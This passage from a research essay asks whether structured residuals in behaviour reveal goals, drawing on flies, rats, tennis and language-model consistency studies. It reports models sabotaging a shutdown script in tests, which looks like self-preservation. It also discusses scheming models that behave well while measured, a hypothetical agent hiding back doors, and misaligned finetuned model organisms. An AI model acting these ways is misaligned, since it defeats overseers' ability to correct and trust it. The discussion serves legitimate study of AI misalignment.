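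Binz and colleagues describe the missing structure as a blend of two simple strategies. This blend is a weighted sum of the ratings in which better experts count for more, and anyone who wants the better product should weigh them that way. If the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, independently of each other, the best expert's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. The two worst together give odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of B, so A is still the better choice, at odds of about 2.6 to 1. A goal therefore explains the behaviour that DeepSeek-R1's rule had missed, as claim 3 requires. But the goal was not new, because the experiment had asked people to choose a product.

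### Criticisms and replies

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments but disputes Centaur's contribution to theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs are not enough to conclude that the model and people think alike.

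These are strong objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less if it is used to find what other theories miss, which only requires it to predict well. As a baseline for measuring goals, Centaur has a different drawback: its input often states the goal. In one of the slot-machine tasks, for example, the instructions tell people to win as many points as possible. Its residual could therefore reveal only goals that people brought with them.

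Critics also say that Centaur takes shortcuts, because it still predicted well when they removed the instructions from a few experiments, or everything except a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this in 27 experiments with eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still with only the earlier choices.

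The models evidently use the details of a task. But they were trained on complete texts, and may have predicted poorly from the altered ones because those were unfamiliar. A model trained only on people's earlier choices might do better than guessing, so the test doesn't measure how well choices can be predicted from earlier choices alone.

Critics also doubt that Centaur can stand in for people. Musslick (2025) finds that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human behaviour, even though it predicts individual choices well. Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from three tasks. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people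 usually recall about seven.

### Newer models and estimated ceilings

Centaur's size matters little for experiments like those it was trained on. Oh and Gobet matched its performance using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion, once they let training adjust more of the model. Their eight main models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, and adding more participants brought diminishing gains. They therefore propose using such models to estimate noise ceilings, including in experiments that never repeat a question. On 18 new experiments, however, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and larger models were still clearly better, so the estimates aren't reliable for unfamiliar tasks. Even on familiar tasks, the models may score similarly because they share a training method that misses the same structure.

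Oh and Gobet also describe several newer systems. Be.FM learns from the behavioural-science literature, Socrates from social surveys, and HumanLLM from social media. GeCCo has a language model write psychological theories as short programs, which predicted choices at least as well as Centaur and the best hand-made theories. Because people can read these programs, it is easier to see whether a goal, a habit or a limit on attention is responsible for a newly discovered pattern.

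Psych-201, the successor to Centaur's training data, is 3.5 times as large, but like the original it doesn't follow the same person from one experiment to another. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for goals, because someone who wants to hedge, or who especially dislikes losses, should behave accordingly in more than one task. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen followed people across tasks and found that those who mixed their answers in one kind of choice tended to do so in others, including choices where mixing could only cost them money.

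## Unpredictable behaviour in animals and competitive games

Animals also respond differently to the same situation. Biologists joke about a "Harvard Law of Animal Behavior": under carefully controlled conditions, "an animal will behave as it damned well pleases". Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) quote this law in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* and test whether such variation is just noise.

The researchers glued each fruit fly to a small copper hook and held it in the middle of a white, evenly lit drum 58 mm across. The fly could beat its wings but not rotate, and for half an hour a meter recorded how hard it tried to turn. In free flight, fruit flies go fairly straight and change direction in sudden jerks. In the drum, these jerks appear as short bursts of turning force, and the researchers analysed the intervals between bursts. For the main group of 13 flies, the drum was blank and stayed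 still whatever the fly did.

If a brain just turns inputs into outputs and adds noise, the bursts should come at random times when the input is constant. The team tried several increasingly complicated kinds of randomness.

In the simplest random model, a burst is equally likely at every moment, but the flies had more long intervals between bursts than this model predicts. A process whose rate fluctuates at random produces enough long intervals, but their order doesn't matter. When the team shuffled each fly's intervals 1,000 times, the shuffled series rarely matched the original on a measure of structure, so for flies the order does matter. A cascade of ten random processes, each driving the next, has a kind of memory, but the version that best matched the flies still had weaker long-range correlations than they did.

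Finally, the team used half of each record to forecast the other half. The forecasts improved when the team gave more weight to past moments that resembled the present one, a sign of a nonlinear process. The improvement was small for the intervals and larger for the raw turning force.

Maye and colleagues concluded that noise can't be the only source of variation in the fly's turns. They think a few unstable circuits in the brain start the turns and amplify tiny differences, which makes the fly hard to predict even though the circuits are deterministic. They call this "genuine spontaneity" and suggest that it evolved because predictable animals are easy to exploit. The intervals between turns also resemble those of a search strategy that works well when food is sparse.

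One weakness is that ruling out particular random processes doesn't establish what the real process is. The order of the intervals could also matter because the fly gradually tired over the half hour. The team's own model of a fly, three linked nonlinear oscillators, didn't settle the question either. The sign of nonlinearity disappeared when they tuned the model to resemble a fly, and restoring it required making the model so unstable that the resemblance was lost.

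*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a 2023 re-analysis of the same recordings, also describes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler decision, in which about 70% of flies walked into the bright arm of a maze and 30% into the dark one. The researchers attribute the choices partly to lasting differences between flies and partly to spontaneity, so accounting for those differences should remove only some of the residual.

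None of this is evidence of goals. One control for the forecasting test was a formula with no goal, which repeatedly replaces a number x with 3.9x(1 − x), plus a little noise. Without the noise, starting from 0.5 gives 0.975, 0.095, 0.336 and so on. The formula showed the same sign of nonlinearity as the flies. Under Claim 2, that any structured residual marks a goal-directed system, both the flies and the formula would count as goal-directed.

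The blank drum also gave the flies nothing to achieve, because their turns had no effect on what they saw. Maye and colleagues assume that the flies badly wanted to escape, but we can't confirm this from the recordings. Another 13 flies could steer relative to a black stripe on the drum, and they kept it in front of them by turning back and forth. The order of their left and right turns had less structure and was closer to a series of coin tosses. The flies without a stripe often turned the same way several times in a row.

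### When randomness is the best strategy

Game theorists use the game matching pennies to study situations in which players benefit from being unpredictable. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* uses a version in which one player is a fox and the other a rabbit. In each round, each player chooses "freeze" or "run". The fox wins if the choices match, and the rabbit wins if they differ.

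Suppose the rabbit runs 70% of the time. A fox that notices can always choose "run" and win 70% of the rounds. If the rabbit runs with probability p, the best fox wins with probability

max(p, 1 − p),

which is lowest when p is one half. But running half the time isn't enough. A rabbit that strictly alternated would lose every round once the fox noticed. The rabbit is safe only if the chance is one half on every round, regardless of what happened before. The same reasoning applies to the fox. When both play like this, neither can do better by changing strategy, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

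This rabbit has a goal and pursues it as well as possible against a fox that exploits patterns, yet the record of its choices looks just like the coin flipper's. The residual is 1 bit per round and has no structure, so the rabbit doesn't count as goal-directed under claim 2, or under claim 3, which requires structure that a goal can explain. Its MEG is zero, as for any uniformly random policy. The rabbit does count as goal-directed under claim 1, but so does the coin flipper.

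An investigator can change the opponent to distinguish a rabbit that is trying to win from one that only flips a coin. If the new fox always runs, the rabbit that is trying to win will learn to freeze, while the other will keep flipping its coin.

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, did something similar with rats. A rat chose between two ports, and a computer tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. The rat could get a reward only if the computer was wrong. Against the weakest of three programs, the rats chose in obvious patterns and earned rewards 42% of the time in the first session. Some rats later learned to outguess this program and earned rewards up to 60% of the time, more than random choice would be expected to earn.

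When the researchers replayed the first-session choices against the two stronger programs, the reward rate fell to 34% and 31%. But rats that actually played the stronger programs earned about as much as those that played the weakest, because their choices had fewer patterns. The rats became more random when being predictable would have lost them more rewards. This difference between opponents is evidence of a goal, since an animal that always chose at random would play all three programs the same way.

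The researchers then secretly changed the task so that the sequence left-left-right (or, for some rats, right-right-left) always earned a reward. A rat that kept repeating the sequence would earn a reward on 33% of its choices, compared with about 16% if it chose at random. By the third session, rats that had faced the middle program were earning rewards on 24% of their choices. Rats that had faced the strongest program were still earning them on only 14.5%, apparently because they had stopped paying attention to which choices worked.

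A further experiment suggests that the second group did care about the reward, although an investigator who looked only at these three sessions might conclude otherwise. When the researchers suppressed a particular input to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that helps animals model their surroundings, the group's sensitivity to feedback returned.

### Escaping from predators

Prey have a reason to be unpredictable, but the animals hunting them may behave quite regularly. Maye and colleagues mention male house flies, which follow a female's evasive turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds. Simple input–output models reproduce the male's path very accurately. Both flies presumably have a goal, the male to catch the female and the female to escape, but only her flight leaves a large residual.

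Many insects, fish, reptiles and mammals flee in a different direction from one attack to the next. Moore, Cooper and colleagues link how unpredictably desert rodents flee to how well they evade predators (*Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, 2017). People who hunt moving targets on a screen also aim less accurately when the targets turn suddenly and unpredictably.

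Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, found no clear benefit to prey from fleeing unpredictably. They built robotic prey that fled when a blue acara, a predatory fish, came within 27 cm. The prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and at random angles for others. Over 20 trials per fish, both groups took about the same time to catch the prey.

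The fish had adapted their approach to the prey. Those with predictable prey approached faster when they could expect it to flee straight ahead, since such prey took longer to catch. Those with unpredictable prey approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder during some of the chases. They may have used more energy this way, but they still caught the prey.

*Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* attributes prey's several preferred escape directions to the time they need to turn and the point where the predator's attack ends. Some of the apparent randomness in escape routes may therefore be a good response to details of the attack that an observer didn't record.

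Predators may also make individuals differ more from each other. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, fruit flies that grew up with spiders varied more in how strongly they favoured left or right turns than flies that grew up without them (0.11 compared with 0.08 on a measure of spread). Such a fly might be easy to predict from its own past turns, but a spider that meets it only once hasn't seen them.

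### Serving in tennis

Tennis offers a test with expert players and high stakes. Serves that always went to the same side would be easy to return. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), treat each point as a small game in which the server chooses a side and the receiver leans towards one. Their illustrative figures for the server's chance of winning the point are as follows.

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
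|---|---|---|
| Serve to the receiver's left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the receiver's right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, serves to either side win 65% of points. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, serves to the left would win 68.5% and serves to the right 61%, so the server should aim left more often. Equal win rates suggest that the receiver is leaning each way in the right proportion.

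This is awkward for claim 3. When both players are at their best, both kinds of serve win equally often, so the outcome they care about, who won the point, no longer helps to predict where the serve went.

Walker and Wooders examined 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches, divided into 40 groups by server and side of the court. Win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one group, whereas chance would produce about two. In a laboratory card game with a similar equilibrium, they differed significantly for 10 of 50 people, whereas chance would produce two or three. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly 500,000 serves and found that men's win rates fitted the theory closely. Women's fitted less well overall, but did fit when the receiver was one of the higher-ranked players.

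The order of the serves fits the theory less well, because even top players change sides too often. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a man who serves equally often to both sides will follow a serve to the right with another one 41.8% of the time, and a woman 34.1%. A receiver who always expected a change would be right about 58% of the time against the man and 66% against the woman. Knowing the previous serve reduces the entropy of the next from 1 bit to 0.98 for the man and 0.93 for the woman.

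With the payoffs in the table, an even mix with no pattern guarantees the server 64% of points. A receiver who fully exploited the man's pattern would reduce this to about 63%. The loss is small, but the pattern still seems to be a flaw in how players pursue their goal. Higher-ranked men show less of this pattern than lower-ranked men, so anyone who took structure as a sign of goals would rank these players in the wrong order.

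Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, disagree with parts of this account. They point out that a receiver may find it easier to return a serve that lands in the same place as the last one. Changing sides would then help the server win, so the pattern could be part of good play.

They also dispute the equal win rates. Their analysis includes serves aimed at the receiver's body and accounts for the score and the two previous first serves. For most of the elite players they studied, some serves won significantly more often than others. They calculate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better serves. The increase is large partly because small gains on each point add up over a game, and the calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, though he eventually would. In the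 model that usually fitted best, servers try to win each point but misjudge their chances with different serves. If that is right, much of the structure comes from mistaken beliefs.

### People trying to be random

Tennis players switch between their options too often to be random. People in laboratories usually do the same when psychologists ask them to imitate a series of coin tosses. Limited short-term memory may be one reason, since people try to make each short stretch look balanced. In the card game that Walker and Wooders re-analysed, 15 of the 50 people made detectably non-random choices, and 13 of those 15 switched too often.

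People seem to behave more randomly when they have a reason to be unpredictable. David Budescu and Amnon Rapoport found in 1994 that people produced better random sequences when playing against an opponent than when asked only to be random. The evidence on training is mixed. Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that feedback improved people's sequences, but Budescu found no significant effect in 1987.

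People may take randomness as a sign of freedom. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (2011), Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner prompted some people to perform a random sequence of actions and others a deterministic one. Those with the random sequence felt they had chosen their actions more freely. In a second experiment, people watched animated agents and judged those that acted randomly to be freer, even when most of the randomness came from the agents' surroundings.

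This may explain some of the appeal of Haldar's idea that agency is the power to surprise. But Ebert and Wegner asked about freedom, and people can see goals without that cue. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a large rectangle that can open and close. Most viewers describe the shapes as having intentions. They would probably find it harder to say what the shapes were trying to do if a coin toss decided every movement.

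## Consistent and inconsistent errors in language models

A language model can attempt the same task thirty times with no memory of its other attempts, so researchers can see directly which of its errors repeat. This is harder with people, who remember their earlier answers, and with fruit flies, which may get tired when held in a drum for half an hour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated attempts in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how AI systems fail. They reason that a system steadily pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend should go wrong in the same way every time, while a "hot mess" should go wrong differently each time. Their study is probably the closest anyone has come to testing on AI whether structure in a residual reveals goals.

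The idea came from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, conjectured that more intelligent things behave less coherently. He had four people list AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, then had 11 others rank all 60 entries, with some people ranking by intelligence and the rest by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey recorded only a few people's impressions, the team looked for a measure it could apply to what models do.

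### Bias and variance

The measure compares each attempt with a target, such as the correct answer. In effect, the baseline predictor predicts that the model will do the task correctly, and the residual is the model's error. Because this baseline is built on the intended goal, the errors can only be evidence of unintended goals.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for software. In SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, a model changes some code, and unit tests check whether the result works. Suppose the code passes a particular test in 24 of 30 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a pass is 0.2. The average result is 0.8, which falls short of the target by 0.2, and squaring this shortfall gives a squared bias of 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance, the spread of the attempts around their own average:

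error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, which here is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. A score of 0 means every error repeats exactly, and a score of 1 means the attempts are right on average and all the error comes from variation between them.

Multiple-choice questions need a version for probabilities. If y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the model's distribution in one attempt, and f̄ is the average over attempts, then

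error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average f̄ is a geometric mean, which one gets by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. The left-hand term is the bias and the other is the variance.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling of its output. For multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples placed before each question, using ten sets of examples and three attempts with each. They collected at least 30 attempts per question, which was enough for stable averages over a set of questions but not always for a single question.

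The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken them. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and safety questions about topics such as self-preservation.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average before answering, then divided them into equal groups. The most consistent result across the tasks was that error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On GPQA, this relationship was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

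Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length had much higher error-incoherence than the others, but about the same accuracy. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions. Inconsistency could also lead to longer reasoning, if a model takes longer to finish when it is wavering between two answers. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length itself causes inconsistency. *The hot mess paper conflates three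 distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

Averaging several attempts helped more. Using 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question, the team found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. But averaging can't undo a mistaken action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

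On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points and compared the final points with the true minimum. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

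Unlike in the other experiments, the variance in this one comes entirely from the choice of starting point. The models always chose their most probable output, so they would always end up in the same place from the same starting point. Anyone who knew the starting point and had a copy of the model could predict the error exactly, so the decomposition counts a perfectly structured residual as variance. Small models that stall on the way to the minimum also have a large bias, though there is no evidence that they are heading anywhere else.

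Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, and that they can say little about open-ended or hidden goals, because measuring bias requires a well-defined target. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. They divide bias into how far a model departs on average from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. If training rewards the wrong thing, however, they expect this part to dominate as models become more capable, because the other errors shrink. Their results therefore provide the least evidence about the case in which a model seems most likely to pursue a wrong outcome consistently.

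Their blog post nevertheless presents the results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to have. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### How being right raises the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the measure in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original team's code.

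| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

A model that answers correctly eight times in nine gets the maximum score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125, though both change their answers equally often. The model in the third row, which leans slightly towards the correct answer, scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly.

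This happens because each attempt names one letter, and the formula treats that letter as a prediction made with complete certainty. The other letters would have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so the code replaces zero with 10⁻¹². In a geometric mean, an option's weight is then roughly 10⁻¹² raised to the share of attempts that did not choose it. If eight attempts choose one answer and one chooses another, the first answer gets about two billion times the weight of the second. The average prediction therefore puts almost all its probability on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and the formula counts all the error as variance, however rare the errors are.

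Graham and colleagues give approximate formulas. If g is the share of attempts with the correct answer and m the share with the most common answer, then

error ≈ 27.6 × (1 − g)

bias² ≈ 27.6 × (m − g)

variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − m).

The number 27.6 is minus the natural logarithm of 10⁻¹². In the first row of the table, g is 1/9 and m is 8/9, so variance divided by error is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

The logarithms make the effect more extreme but don't create it. In the SWE-bench example, the code passed 80% of the time and error-incoherence was 0.8. For a single unit test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio, error-incoherence, is always p. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that, if one picks a failure at random and runs the task again, the new attempt passes the same test. This would help an engineer decide whether to retry, but it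 isn't obviously a measure of how messy a model is.

The same arithmetic can make a model look less coherent as it improves. Suppose a small model attempts two questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer to the first every time and gets the second right six times. Its error-incoherence is 4/(10 + 4), or 0.29. A larger model always gets the first question right and gets the second right nine times. It strays from its usual answer once in 20 attempts, compared with four times for the small model, but its error-incoherence is 1/1, or 1, because learning the answer to the first question removed all ten consistent errors.

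Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on the hardest fifth of MMLU:

- the entropy of the answers to each question
- how often two attempts at a question disagree
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, and they did so on GPQA too. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

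The two teams are partly measuring different things. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias and variance both shrink as models grow, and say they care about the proportion of each. Larger models can contradict themselves less often while a larger share of their few remaining errors is inconsistent. But if this share rises because a model has lost some misconceptions, we can't infer anything about its goals from the rise.

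This criticism weakens the result about reasoning length less. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, which alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. When the team compared attempts at the same question, accuracy hardly differed. As of early December 2026, Hägele and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly to the re-analysis.

### Ambiguity and indifference

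Graham and colleagues also object to treating variation as incoherence. A perfectly coherent agent can give different answers to the same question because the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference among the answers.

Their example of ambiguity comes from tests in which models worked through a series of problems and were instructed to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the sabotage mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models had apparently interpreted an unclear instruction differently on different attempts.

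As an example of indifference, they cite a study in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and a mere association with a country's name could decide which one. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The delivery robot's record shows the same kind of residual when the robot flips a coin between two equally good routes.

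Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes as far as possible by writing 175 short, clear questions in which the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Others are about what tools the model has, or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend. The model can answer in its own words, so it can say that it has no preference. Saying this every time counts as consistent.

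Each model answered each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers so that those in different groups contradict each other and those in the same group don't. The score is the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. One answer that contradicts the other 19 gives 0.20 nats, and an even split between two groups gives 0.69.

The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get this average if one of its 20 answers differed from the others on three questions in ten and all 20 agreed on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

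The sorting seems reliable. When Opus sorted the same answers again in a different order, its two results matched 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position, and a much smaller model's results matched Opus's just as often. Opus also sorted 87 artificial sets perfectly, including some in which only one answer in 20 differed.

These low scores are compatible with the finding about long reasoning. The questions are short, and the researchers switched reasoning off or kept it low, so the test barely covers the conditions under which Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency. The researchers also admit that the questions they consider clear-cut overlap with those that companies train their models to answer consistently, which favours those models.

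### Models finetuned on narrow data

The contrast with finetuned models is much larger. Safety researchers often train a model on a narrow set of bad examples to create a "model organism", a stand-in for a dangerous AI that they can study. One well-known example was trained to answer coding requests with code that had undisclosed security flaws, and it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations too. On Graham and colleagues' questions, a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way scored 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question.

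Ordinary GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers when asked 20 times who it was. The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. When it was asked about unintended goals, one of its answers was that it strove for power and influence, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place. Someone who asked only once could easily have reported either as the model's goal.

Another model was trained on harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers described it as taking on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. It seems to bring up Hitler whatever the subject, which one wouldn't expect of a stable character with its own aims.

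Some of this inconsistency could come from lost ability. The model trained on insecure code scored 78% on school maths problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But the Hitler model scored 95% and still gave contradictory answers, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation. Adding written-out reasoning to the training data reduced the entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats in three models. For models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored normal consistency.

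If researchers test a measure of goals on a model that supposedly has a known bad goal, a low score may be correct if that goal changes from one attempt to the next. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results on such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them, and argues for judging the models by several criteria at once. *Narrow finetuning is different* also advises caution, but points out that a future model's tendency to scheme might be as fragile as the behavior of these stand-ins, in which case an inconsistent stand-in could be realistic.

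### Spread that depends on the framing

Hägele and colleagues count everything that fails to repeat as variance, but some of it may result from a variable that changed between attempts. Graham and colleagues tested one such variable, the framing of a question. They asked each of 20 mostly factual questions in three ways. For example, one version asked neutrally whether sugar makes children hyperactive, another added that a paediatrician says it does, and a third added that a random blog says it does. They collected 20 answers to each version, which gave them 60 answers per question to sort into groups.

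If G is the group an answer belongs to and V is the framing, the total spread splits into two parts:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V).

The mutual information I(G; V) is the part of the spread that the framing accounts for, and H(G | V) is the spread that remains among answers to the same version. This is a simple case of the split between structured and unstructured residual. The baseline predictor is given the question but not the framing, so its residual is H(G), and the framing is the further variable that may help to predict that residual.

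Two hypothetical models each answer 15 times out of 60 that sugar makes children hyperactive. The first does so in 15 of the 20 answers given after the paediatrician's opinion and never otherwise. The second does so five times in 20 under every framing. Both have a total spread of 0.56 nats. The framing accounts for 0.37 nats of the first model's spread, leaving 0.19, and for none of the second's.

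In the test, every frontier model averaged less than 0.08 nats of spread, and half of them never contradicted themselves. The model trained on insecure code averaged 0.54 nats, and one trained to exploit flawed scoring rules averaged 0.64. When a model's answers had a large spread, the spread within each framing was several times larger than the part that depended on the framing. Some of that apparent dependence is probably also chance, because with 60 answers in four groups, even a model that ignored the framing would typically seem to have about 0.05 nats of it.

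So most of the finetuned models' residual has no structure that these framings can reveal. Another variable, such as the first few words of each answer, might still reveal some. Dependence on the framing also isn't enough to show a goal. One question is whether the model would quietly acquire computing power or influence, and the framings present the conversation as either a safety evaluation or off the record. If a model said no under evaluation and yes off the record, concealment would be a natural explanation. If it called detox teas effective only when the user sells them, it might be trying to please the user, or just continuing the text in the direction the prompt suggests. The mutual information could be the same in all these cases. It can support claim 2, that any structured residual marks a goal-directed system, but claim 3 requires showing that the changes in the answers serve an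 outcome.

### Why a repeated error need not be a goal

The best argument for linking bias to goals comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A capable system with the wrong objective can identify the action that best serves that objective and has no reason to vary, so its failures should be consistent. If its objective changed every day, it would keep undoing its own work and achieve little. The commenter's example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, and did so reliably.

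This supports the claim that a steady wrong goal leads to repeated errors, but Hägele and colleagues' reading of bias depends on inferring the goal from the errors. A program that always runs to the right would make the same error as the agent, just as the clockwork mouse made the same moves as the hungry one. RobertM, who wrote the post, similarly objects that bias from a lack of ability isn't the same as bias from an inclination. He adds that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as extremely coherent. In his reply, Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model.

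Studies have traced repeated errors in language models to several causes unrelated to goals. One such study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, is a 2026 audit in which different people ran the same tests. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person on 28% of the GPQA cases. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every run gave C. But when the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 still favoured the same answer content in only 56% of cases, and a smaller model did so in 35%. Part of the consistency therefore came from a preference for a position in the list. In at least one case, the model's consistent answer may have been right and the answer key wrong.

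Misconceptions also cause consistent errors, because a model that has learned something false will apply it reliably. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with equal scores on a medical exam, those that applied medical concepts more consistently were also more prone to known medical mistakes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) relates agreement on wrong answers to biases that all of a model's attempts share, including errors that depend on how probable a piece of text is.

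A model can also have a goal without showing measurable bias. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model that schemes against its users fits the framework well, because it would reliably bring about an outcome they don't want. But such a model could look friendly while anyone was measuring it, as RobertM notes in the comments on his post. The decomposition can detect only errors in outcomes that someone scores. If a coding agent passed all the unit tests but hid a back door in a different place each time, its measured error would be zero.

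Another commenter points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would look incoherent. For example, a rabbit may run or freeze at random to escape a fox. One of the original team replied to the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they studied. *From drift to hot mess failures* uses that term to separate questions of reliability from claims about agency.

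Changing the task can narrow down the cause of a repeated error. If a model keeps choosing a wrong answer because it is listed third, shuffling the options changes its choice. An error caused by a misconception persists after shuffling but should disappear when the prompt supplies the missing fact. If the model keeps giving a wrong answer because of the answer's consequences, correcting the facts won't help, but changing those consequences should change its answer.

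## Testing language models for goals

Researchers can also look for goals directly by giving a language model a goal and seeing how well the model pursues it. Failure is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability to do better or may not be using the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues try to distinguish these two causes by measuring the model's abilities separately.

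### Falling short of measured ability

Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model scores 1 if it does everything it can, even if it can't do much, and 0 if it does no better than random choice.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can by stacking two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.4 cm for the average of four. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers separately ask it for the height of a single block and record its errors. A simulation then adds similar errors to the true heights, picks the two blocks that appear tallest, and calculates the tower's true height.

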